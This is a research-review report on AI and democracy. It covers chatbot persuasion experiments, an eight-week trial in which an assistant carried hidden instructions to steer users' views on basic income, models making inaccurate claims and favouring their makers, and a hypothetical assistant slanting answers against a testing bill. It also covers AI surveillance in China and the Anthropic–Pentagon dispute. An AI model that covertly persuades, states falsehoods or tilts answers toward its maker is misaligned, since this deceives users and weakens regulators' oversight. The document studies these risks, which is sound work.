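Whether chatbots persuade better than people depends on who the people are and what format they use. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. In a second experiment, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as a newer chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than expert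 human persuaders on British policy issues when both sides had to type.

### Training, tailoring and false claims

Bigger models were more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but training mattered more than size. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial build. A company could therefore make its assistant more persuasive without a larger model.

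Its opponents could do the same. The researchers took a small, freely available model, had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In Kunievsky's model only a ruling elite can use AI to persuade, but the technology itself doesn't seem to impose that limit. An audience is harder to get than a persuasive chatbot.

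Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, party and reasons for their current view, increased the effect by only 0.4 points on average. Halden's assistant might therefore persuade the nurse and the shopkeeper nearly as well with the same general case against the bill as with arguments tailored to each of them.

Filling the conversation with facts made chatbots more persuasive. Of eight strategies, the most successful was telling the model to provide information and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. In Canada, when Lin and colleagues told the chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre to avoid facts, its effect on voting intentions fell from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5.

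Many of the extra claims were inaccurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30% of these were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average across the study. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to the facts, but the chatbots still made false claims, more often when they supported right-leaning candidates.

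The errors don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Fact-checking is therefore a limited defence. An assistant that gave users 20 true points against an AI testing rule and none in favour would pass any fact-check, and it might change their minds as effectively as one that made false claims.

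### How long the effects last

Real opinions drift part of the way back after they shift, unlike those in Kunievsky's model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift a month after talking to GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, as did almost the same share of the teacher's effect.

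Lin and colleagues' evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the usual summary suggests. The usual figure, that about a third of the effect lasted over a month, is based on how well the change in each person's view just after the conversation predicted the change still present at follow-up. When they compared the randomly assigned groups directly, about 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which was not distinguishable from zero. That comparison had fewer participants and could easily have missed a real effect, but it is the only one of the two that random assignment protects from other explanations. The groups did still differ by about 3 percentage points on one measure, the intention to vote for Harris.

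Persuading people just before a vote therefore looks more effective than persuading them a year ahead, though none of these studies followed people for close to a year.

### The cost of getting someone to talk

Survey experiments pay people to talk to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate what it would cost a political campaign to find people to have these conversations.

Chen and colleagues began with video advertisements, which cost about 5 cents per viewer. Their survey experiment suggested that a video would have changed the minds of about 5% of viewers a month later, but people watching at home pay far less attention. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain outside the survey. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Using the lowest, the researchers estimated that an advertisement persuades 0.05% of viewers, at a cost of $100 per voter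 persuaded.

The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, or $2.64 when they offered a $1 reward. Recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, cost $2.39 per conversation. If 5% of these conversations changed a mind, each persuaded voter would cost between $48 and $74.

Chatbots look cheaper in this calculation mainly because it discounts the effect of the advertisements by 99% but doesn't discount the effect of the chatbots. If the advertisements kept 14% of their effect, the experts' median, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbots also kept only 14%, they would cost between about $340 and $530. The finding that few people want to talk to the chatbot is firmer. Meta showed the version with the reward to 8,253 users, and 73 of them sent the chatbot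 at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimated that, at that rate, advertising to 130 million Americans would gain about 57,000 votes.

Halden wouldn't have this problem, because its users already talk to its assistant every day. Chen and colleagues estimate that a conversation costs about 5 cents to run, so by the same arithmetic Halden could persuade a voter for $1. That assumes every conversation is about the bill, but most people open an assistant to do things like plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet. Halden would have to wait for users to ask about the bill or find a way to bring it up.

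### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the second option. They built an assistant of their own, with web search, voice and most of the other features of a commercial one, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. People used it for four weeks so that they would become familiar with it and begin to trust it. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

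- 1,422 people used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people used an unmodified version.
- 632 people used the unmodified version and then, at the end, had one overt conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view of UBI.

The assistant had hidden instructions to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, then argue against the participant's view of UBI in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. Participants in all three groups received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

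Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they thought views on it would be easy to shift. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians from both parties have backed similar ideas, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about money and work. AI developers have also shown an interest in UBI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chairs a non-profit that has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

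| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views of UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The interval for the stealth effect touches zero. The effect passed the preregistered test, which was only of whether opinion moved in the intended direction (p = 0.025), but a cautious reader could still call the effect unproven. Even the top of the interval, 0.069, is less than a fifth of the overt effect, so the trial gives good reason to think that this kind of stealth persuasion is far weaker than the survey experiments suggest. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign that one was building up.

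The comparison slightly favors overt persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect minutes after the conversation, when it was probably at its peak, but measured the stealth effect after mentions that could have been weeks old. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first stealth result was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted. If the effect had faded to 40% of its original size, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 0.14 would have remained, still four times the stealth effect.

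### Why stealth persuasion did so little

Over the eight weeks, only 60% of the stealth group had a conversation in which UBI came up. The figure was about a third after five weeks, so the researchers raised it by adding an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggesting economic topics on the home screen.

If only explicit mentions of UBI can change views of UBI, the other 40% can't have contributed anything to the average, and the effect on each person reached was

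0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

Velez and colleagues' own estimate is 0.068. It is higher because they counted only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and being in the stealth group raised the chance of having such a conversation by 51 percentage points instead of 60. By either estimate, reaching everybody would at most double the total effect, which would still be less than a fifth of the overt effect.

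So most of the gap must come from the conversations themselves. The sentences about UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one, and a passing remark can't hold much of the evidence that made chatbots persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

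The remarks may have had an effect that wore off quickly. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. But those people were in that group because of what they chose to talk about, so this result is only suggestive.

A weak model does not explain this result. In a separate survey experiment, the two models that powered the assistant, DeepSeek V3.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, moved views of UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in one conversation. Velez and colleagues also cite *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared models from four companies, as evidence that Claude Sonnet models are unusually persuasive.

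A smaller test during the first four weeks may be more relevant to AI regulation than the main trial. The researchers told the assistant either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account, and paid everyone to discuss social media with it. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The instructions were similar to those in the main trial, but here the subject was sure to come up.

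Halden's assistant works in the same way when users ask it about the testing bill. It doesn't have to find a way to bring up the bill, because the user already has. A slanted answer might then have about five times the average effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion, but only on the people who ask. About one user in five would have to ask about the bill for slanted answers to move average opinion across all users by 0.034.

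That seems a lot to expect for a technical bill. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, just before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of US conversations with Claude that week concerned elections or voting, while politics, public policy and social issues together made up almost 6%. These are shares of conversations rather than people, and a person who has hundreds of conversations a year will probably raise politics in some of them. But someone who asks about elections may never ask about AI testing.

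A company could slant its chatbot more heavily than the one in this trial, but the slant might be obvious, as it was when Grok inserted claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations in May 2025. Even with the milder slant in this trial, the stealth group rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the unmodified group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations, and people used the assistant just as much during the trial. Where one company supplies most people's news, dissatisfied users may also have no better alternative.

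Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to use overt persuasion to have much effect, and that overt persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. Their data fit the first claim, but they tested only one issue and changed only the assistant's instructions. A company could also retrain the model to be more persuasive or change which sources it draws on. The claim about regulation assumes a regulator able to act, and the feedback loop would damage that ability.

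### Telling people what the chatbot is for

People might resist persuasion better if they knew it was happening. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested that approach in the week before the rule took effect. The researchers had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and varied only what people saw on the screen around the conversation.

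The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points, effectively the same amount, with a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information.

A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. This cut the shift to 6.3 points. These participants also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. Disclosure could therefore counteract the feedback loop both by weakening the persuasion and by increasing demand for rules against it.

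This remedy has limits. The remaining 6.3-point effect would still be large for a political campaign, and warnings may become less effective once people have seen hundreds of them. Someone also has to make companies disclose their real instructions. If an assistant favours its maker because of something in its training data, there may be no instruction to disclose.

Suspicion of bias has a similar protective effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, it was less convincing to those who saw it as politically biased. But the chatbot was defending the consensus among economists. A company or politician who disliked an assistant's accurate answers could make those answers less convincing by calling the assistant biased.

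### Whether chatbots favour the companies that made them

Halden's assistant slants its answers towards its maker. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) looked for the same tendency in real models. They collected 206 damaging news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 prompts. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story, without being told which model had written it.

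Finke and Casper measured how much more favourable the answers from a company's models were when they were about that company. They allowed for differences in how favourable each model is to companies in general and in how bad each story is. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means the most favourable possible answers about the maker and the least favourable about other companies.

| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
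|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are far too large to be chance. The last three are indistinguishable from zero, so building a chatbot does not inevitably produce favouritism. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended the favouritism. Training on employees' writing might produce it by accident, or a model might develop it by itself. At all four companies with a clear effect, the newest and most capable model showed the least favouritism. That could mean the problem is shrinking, or that newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

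One of the 25 prompts asked whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more. Finke and Casper give an example, which they chose for being especially favourable, in which a DeepSeek model was shown a news report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. The model answered that the accusation did not justify more regulation of DeepSeek. Their main results combine this prompt with the other 24, so they don't show how often models defend their makers against regulation.

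A model that favours its maker on one subject does not necessarily favour it on others. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely today's type of language model was to lead by 2035 to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task). The question came with a social media post that tagged one of several AI companies. Two OpenAI models gave the same probability whether or not the post tagged OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google, a slight bias against its maker.

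Neither result shows whether models argue for their makers' positions on actual AI bills. Researchers could test this by asking each model about pending bills and comparing its answers with what its maker has told legislators. Finke and Casper also did not test whether the slanted answers changed any reader's mind. There is good evidence that some models are slightly partial and that chatbots can persuade, but these findings come from separate experiments.

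### From UBI to AI regulation

None of the persuasion trials was about AI regulation. The closest topic was UBI, but an assistant that argues about UBI is not defending its own maker. People might discount what Halden's assistant tells them about a bill to regulate Halden, as they would discount a car dealer's opinion of a competitor, or it might not occur to them to do so. Researchers could settle this fairly cheaply by having participants ask different companies' assistants about the same AI bill and then measuring participants' support for it.

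Other kinds of influence, such as an assistant leaving a subject out, would need different designs. If Halden's assistant never includes the testing bill in anyone's morning news summary, a trial that counts persuasive conversations will record no exposure. Velez and colleagues could have tested this with their platform's daily digest, but they put the same economics story in everyone's. A trial of omission would remove a subject from some people's digests and test whether those people ever found out about it.

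Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend using the same assistant, during which their trust in it could grow. In Velez and colleagues' trial, the stealth effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who already trusted the assistant and 0.021 among those who didn't, though the difference could easily be due to chance. People could equally learn from long use which answers to ignore.

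The participants in these trials were also members of the public, whereas an AI bill depends on a few hundred legislators and their advisers. Most people in the UBI trial were protected because the subject rarely came up, but that would not protect an adviser who asks an assistant for help with a briefing on the testing bill. Advisers also hear from experts, lobbyists on several sides and constituents (some of whose letters AI now writes), so they would have more views to weigh against a slanted answer. No randomised trial described here has measured which effect is larger.

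A political slant is hardest to study when several companies' assistants share it. A trial compares people who use a slanted assistant with people who don't, and if every popular assistant had the same slant, there would be no comparison group. Halden's rivals would gladly expose its scandals, but they have much less reason to correct a slant against a testing rule that would cost them all money. Finke and Casper's method would also miss a shared slant, because it measures only how a company's models differ from everyone else's.

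## Data on AI surveillance and political dissent

The best data on what happens when a government uses AI against people who already oppose it come from China, where police purchases of facial recognition seem to have reduced unrest and also helped the companies that sold it. In democracies, researchers have documented which systems the police use but have done little to measure whether people protest less because of them.

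### Unrest and police purchases in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested both directions of a possible loop. They asked whether AI helps an autocratic government keep control, and whether that government's demand for control helps AI companies innovate. They combined three sets of records:

- 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, from a database that extracts events from news articles. It counts demands and threats, such as a threatened boycott, as well as protests.
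- Nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between facial recognition companies and public security bodies such as the police.
- The software that 7,837 facial recognition companies registered with the government.

One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

The Chinese state controls the press, so a database built from news articles could miss a lot of unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

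The police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had about 18 more episodes of unrest, or one standard deviation, the local police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the following quarter, or about 0.20 standard deviations. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts per quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

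Purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by about twice as much on the same scale. A year after buying the AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. These changes suggest that the police bought the technology to use it, not just for show.

### Separating cause from coincidence

A city with a booming economy might have both more unrest and more money for police technology, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this problem.

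When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in one prefecture protest too. The researchers combined 18 measures of the weather, such as thunder, visibility and rainfall, with whether there was unrest elsewhere that day. An algorithm chose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The researchers then tested whether the predicted unrest led police departments to buy more facial recognition. Police departments have no obvious reason to buy it because of a thunderstorm, so any extra purchases should be a response to the unrest.

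With this method, the effect rose from 0.20 standard deviations to between 0.35 and 0.38. These larger estimates are less certain than they appear because they come from a single random division of the data. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 100 different divisions, the median was 0.241, much closer to the simple comparison. Bad weather could also affect purchases in another way, such as by damaging the local economy, but accounting for local income and government revenue barely changed the result.

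### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Beraja and colleagues compared how strongly the weather affected unrest in places with more and less police AI. Comparing the amount of unrest directly would be misleading, because the police buy more AI where there is more unrest.

In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, weather that was one standard deviation more favourable to unrest increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same weather increased unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. When the researchers measured AI and cameras together, the reduction was more than 60%. Cameras without facial recognition had no clear effect.

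Good local government, which might lead to both more technology purchases and calmer populations, does not seem to explain the result. If it did, facial recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and banks should also have appeared to reduce unrest, and it didn't. Past unrest did not explain the result either. But the police still chose where to buy the technology, and the main estimate was statistically significant at the usual level in only two of the four versions of the analysis.

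Police AI seems to have reduced unrest mainly in the quarters when it would otherwise have been highest. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had about the same amount of unrest as others, with a difference of less than 0.01 standard deviations. Reducing these peaks may be what a government most wants, since a wave of protest threatens it more than steady, low-level protest.

### What the companies gained

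To test the other direction, Beraja and colleagues studied companies after they won their first government contract, if it was with a public security body and local unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. They treated these contracts as politically motivated, though the records don't include a motive.

| Extra software products over two years | Compared with companies that won no contract | Compared with companies whose first contract, after similar unrest, was with another public body |
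|---|---|---|
| All software | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| For government use | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| For commercial use | 5.1 | 5.5 |

(The total includes general-purpose software that fits neither category.)

The gain of 10.7 products is an increase of nearly half. When the researchers used the weather to predict where unrest would occur, the gain was 9.3 products. Before the contracts, these companies did not produce more software than others, and their output was not growing faster.

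The second comparison is a harder test, because winning any government contract might help a company. Its result is less stable. When the researchers adjusted for the size of the company and of the contract, the gain fell from 9.8 products to 4.0, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A version using the weather still showed a clear gain of about 4. The researchers argue that the adjustment may remove part of the real effect, since money is one way a contract could help a company innovate.

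A company that processes images for the police can also use what it learns from the data in products for shops, which would explain why companies produced more commercial software too. Companies with politically motivated contracts were also about three times as likely to start exporting. Most of the new products were probably modest improvements, and the number of registrations doesn't show how important each product was.

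### A loop that never needed to escape regulation

*AI-tocracy* comes closer than any other study described here to measuring a complete loop. AI strengthened state control, and the state's demand for control strengthened AI companies. Companies also wrote more surveillance software for the government after these contracts. To complete the loop, the researchers inferred that this software made later control more effective, but they did not test whether it reduced unrest further.

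If unrest leads the police to buy AI, and AI reduces unrest, then successful purchases should reduce later ones, which weakens the loop. The loop reinforces itself only if better technology and the government's general appetite for control outweigh this effect. The estimates are in different units and cover different periods, so they can't be multiplied to calculate the loop's overall strength. Beraja and colleagues also caution that they do not believe China's political stability comes mainly from AI, or that its AI industry comes mainly from repression.

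The study provides little evidence about the third link, in which a weakened institution constrains AI developers less. China was an autocracy before its police bought facial recognition, so there were no competitive national elections for AI to damage. The government also didn't need voters or protesters to help it control companies. According to the paper, Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, disappeared into detention for months after angering the Communist Party. Chinese AI companies gained customers and data from the loop, but they didn't gain any freedom from the state.

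The innovation half of the loop would probably also work in a democracy, because a police contract brings a company money and data under any political system. Beraja and colleagues compare their findings with the American military research that helped create the internet.

It is less clear that the other half would. In Acemoglu's model of protest, surveillance deters people only if the state can punish those it identifies. Someone photographed at a legal march in a country with independent courts has less to fear than someone photographed in Heilongjiang. But a foreign student who could lose a visa has more to fear than a citizen at the same march. Surveillance might therefore silence a vulnerable minority first, without much effect on the size of the crowd.

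### Exports and democratic decline

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by the same four economists, covers 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and similar technology between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215.

They found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import surveillance AI. This is a comparison with how much other advanced technology, such as robots, these countries import. In absolute terms, mature democracies bought more, with an average of 18.2 deals per country against 8.5. The difference was in the suppliers:

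| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest. Their imports had not been rising beforehand, and their imports of other advanced technology from China did not follow the same pattern. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of their political institutions.

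That decline is weak evidence that the technology damaged democracy. It coincided with the purchases, but a government that is becoming more repressive may buy cameras and put pressure on judges in the same year. Beraja and colleagues describe the imports as part of a wider effort to consolidate control. The cameras could have made that effort more successful, or could just be a sign of it.

In mature democracies, the researchers found no decline in the quality of elections when the country imported Chinese surveillance AI, and no rise in imports after unrest. This is the most direct evidence that the Chinese result may not apply to them, though elections can remain fair while people become more afraid to protest, and the data stop in 2021. The finding is also consistent with a threshold: surveillance AI may have little effect where courts and elections are strong, but help to end democracy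 where they are already failing.

The loop can also cross borders through exports. Police contracts in one country can improve a product that another country's government uses against its critics. The second country's parliament may have no say over how the developer builds its models, though it could still ban the purchase.

### Police AI in democracies

*From Democracies to Autocracies* traced the development and use of six AI systems, one each in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The American system, made by Flock Safety, reads car number plates. The British one scans faces from police vans, and the Dutch one, SlimmeCheck, screened welfare applications.

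The researchers expected to find that different features enabled abuse under different kinds of government. They found several of the same features in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations:

- Police could use data that other agencies had collected for administrative purposes.
- Gaps in the law did little to deter misuse.
- Staff did not follow the procedures that were supposed to keep a human in charge.
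- Some systems recorded characteristics that could identify members of vulnerable groups.

According to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a system split between many organisations could be as risky as one under central control, because each organisation could treat oversight as another's responsibility. This warning is relevant to countries like the United States, where thousands of police forces buy their own technology. A legislature might find no national surveillance system and overlook local ones that could do much the same job.

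These cases show that democracies use systems that could help a government repress its critics, but not that the systems have reduced dissent. They also can't show how common the problems are, because the researchers picked the six cases partly because there was enough public information about them.

The same distinction applies to US federal agencies that use AI on immigrants, protesters or critics. A contract can prove that an agency bought a tool, and court documents may prove that it used the tool against a particular person, but neither shows how many other people decided to stay quiet.

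The method in *AI-tocracy* could help fill this gap. Researchers could test whether good weather brings out fewer protesters in American or British cities after the police adopt facial recognition, compared with cities that have not adopted it. They would need to study residents with and without secure legal status separately, or they could miss the effect on the people most likely to be afraid. Effects on journalism and organising would be harder to measure, because there is no record when a source decides not to call a reporter or when people are too afraid to start a campaign group.

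### Governments that depend on AI developers

Surveillance affects the loop through protest. A government's security work could also affect the loop more directly, by changing the government's relationship with the companies it is supposed to regulate.

Suppose the army in Halden's country uses Halden's model to plan its operations. Because the government depends on the model, ministers might drop the testing bill for fear of delaying the next version. Or they might use the government's spending to control the company, by threatening to cancel the contract unless Halden lets the police use its assistant for surveillance.

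Which of these happens should depend partly on how many suppliers there are. Halden has the stronger position if only it can do the work, but the government does if three rivals can replace Halden within months. Even then, the rivals may all oppose mandatory testing, and a government can replace one company much more easily than a whole industry.

In their work on China, Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government with a lasting need for AI may find it easier to promise companies that it won't seize their property. This hints at leniency toward AI companies, but they did not test the idea, and protection from seizure is very different from freedom from regulation.

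### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic is a recent example of a government using contracts to control an AI developer. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

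Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused on 26 February.

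The government did more than end the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the first measures, according to Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

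Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She called the government's evidence "slim" and wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". Her ruling struck down one of the two designations and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

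On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

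The dispute is good evidence against the idea that governments and AI developers are natural allies. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic even though it was using Claude in its operations. It depended on Claude to some extent, since it allowed up to 180 days to remove the models from its systems, but it had other suppliers. The government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for a few weeks in June 2026, so dependence had not stopped it from acting against a developer.

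But punishing a developer is different from regulating AI. The government punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its product, and other companies could see what might happen if they refused too. Anthropic told the courts that it had lost billions of dollars in business. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, an earlier order in the case, reports that outside groups told Judge Lin the measures were discouraging open discussion of AI safety. These are claims made in a lawsuit, and nobody has measured the effect. If they are right, the government became harsher towards one developer while the public lost some of its protection from surveillance. The dispute shows that the Pentagon would not accept a contract that ruled out using Claude to watch Americans, but it does not show that the Pentagon was using Claude this way.

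The Pentagon's side also has a democratic argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump, objects to a company controlling lawful military uses of a technology the armed forces rely on. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a company that can refuse a government's request could later drop its own restrictions. But "any lawful use" is only as restrictive as the law. Where Congress has not banned a kind of surveillance, the company's terms may be the only barrier, and removing them makes the public more dependent on a legislature that the feedback loop could weaken.

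An earlier order in the Washington case suggests that dependence on AI can also affect judges. In April, the same three judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed the financial harm to one company against the military's access to "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The order was temporary, and courts often defer to the military in wartime. But if judges come to see AI as essential to national security, they may apply the same reasoning to citizens who sue over surveillance.

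None of this tests whether governments regulate the AI industry as a whole lightly because they need it. To test that, researchers would have to check whether ministers and agencies become less supportive of binding rules as they buy more AI, and whether new laws exempt the uses that governments care about most. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. That exemption may owe more to the EU's treaties, which leave national security to member states, than to any company's influence.

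## Evidence on control of news, social media and chatbots

Someone who controls what people read could weaken democracy without any surveillance. Owners of newspapers and television channels had this control long before AI, so researchers have had time to measure its effects. A slanted source can change votes, usually slightly, and a social media feed can change people's opinions on policy. AI gives owners finer control over what each person sees, and it may take readers away from the newspapers that would report on those owners. There is no good evidence yet that anyone has used this control to protect AI developers from regulation.

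### Fox News and the 2000 election

Rupert Murdoch launched the Fox News Channel in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies carried it in about 20% of American towns. Its coverage was well to the right of other national television news. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared how votes changed in 9,256 towns with and without the channel.

Whether a town got Fox News depended largely on its cable company. AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed with Fox early, carried the channel in 32.5% of its towns. Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5%. After allowing for geography and the type of cable system, the researchers found the towns with and without Fox News had similar populations and similar voting records before the channel arrived.

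Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. That came to about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election that George W. Bush won by 537 votes in Florida. Republicans also gained in Senate races, most of which Fox News hardly covered, so the channel seems to have changed viewers' general political outlook as well as their opinion of Bush. The effect had not faded by 2004. It was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which suggests that competition reduced Fox News's influence.

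DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, if viewers include anyone who remembered watching it in the past week. The estimate was 11% to 28% if viewers include only those who had watched for at least half an hour at a time.

This is strong evidence that a slanted source can change an election, but weaker evidence that an owner could use one to protect another business, because viewers became more supportive of a party, not of a rule that would have helped Murdoch in particular.

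### One large source or ten small ones

In *Media Power*, Prat (2015) calculated the maximum influence a media owner could have with a given audience. The calculation uses the owner's attention share, which is the average share of voters' news that comes from that owner. Someone who follows four sources counts as a quarter of a voter for each. In the simplest version, where voters believe what they are told and remember one item of news, an owner with attention share a can overturn a lead of up to a/(1 − a).

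Suppose 40% of voters in Halden's country get all their news from Halden's assistant and vote as it suggests, while everyone else gets honest news. A candidate the assistant opposes must win about 83% of the other voters to get half of all votes. If everyone had received honest news, a candidate that popular would have won by about 83% to 17%. The assistant can therefore overturn a lead of up to about 67 points.

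If ten independent sources each had 4% of voters instead, any one of them could overturn a lead of at most about 4 points. Together they could do as much as the assistant, but only if they all supported the same candidate. If five supported each candidate, their effects would cancel out. If each picked a candidate at random, all ten would pick the same one about once in 500 elections.

The assistant's influence also depends on whether its users have other sources. If they divided their attention equally between it and three honest newspapers, its attention share would fall to 10%, and it could overturn a lead of 11 points. Audience figures would not show this change, because the assistant would have as many users as before.

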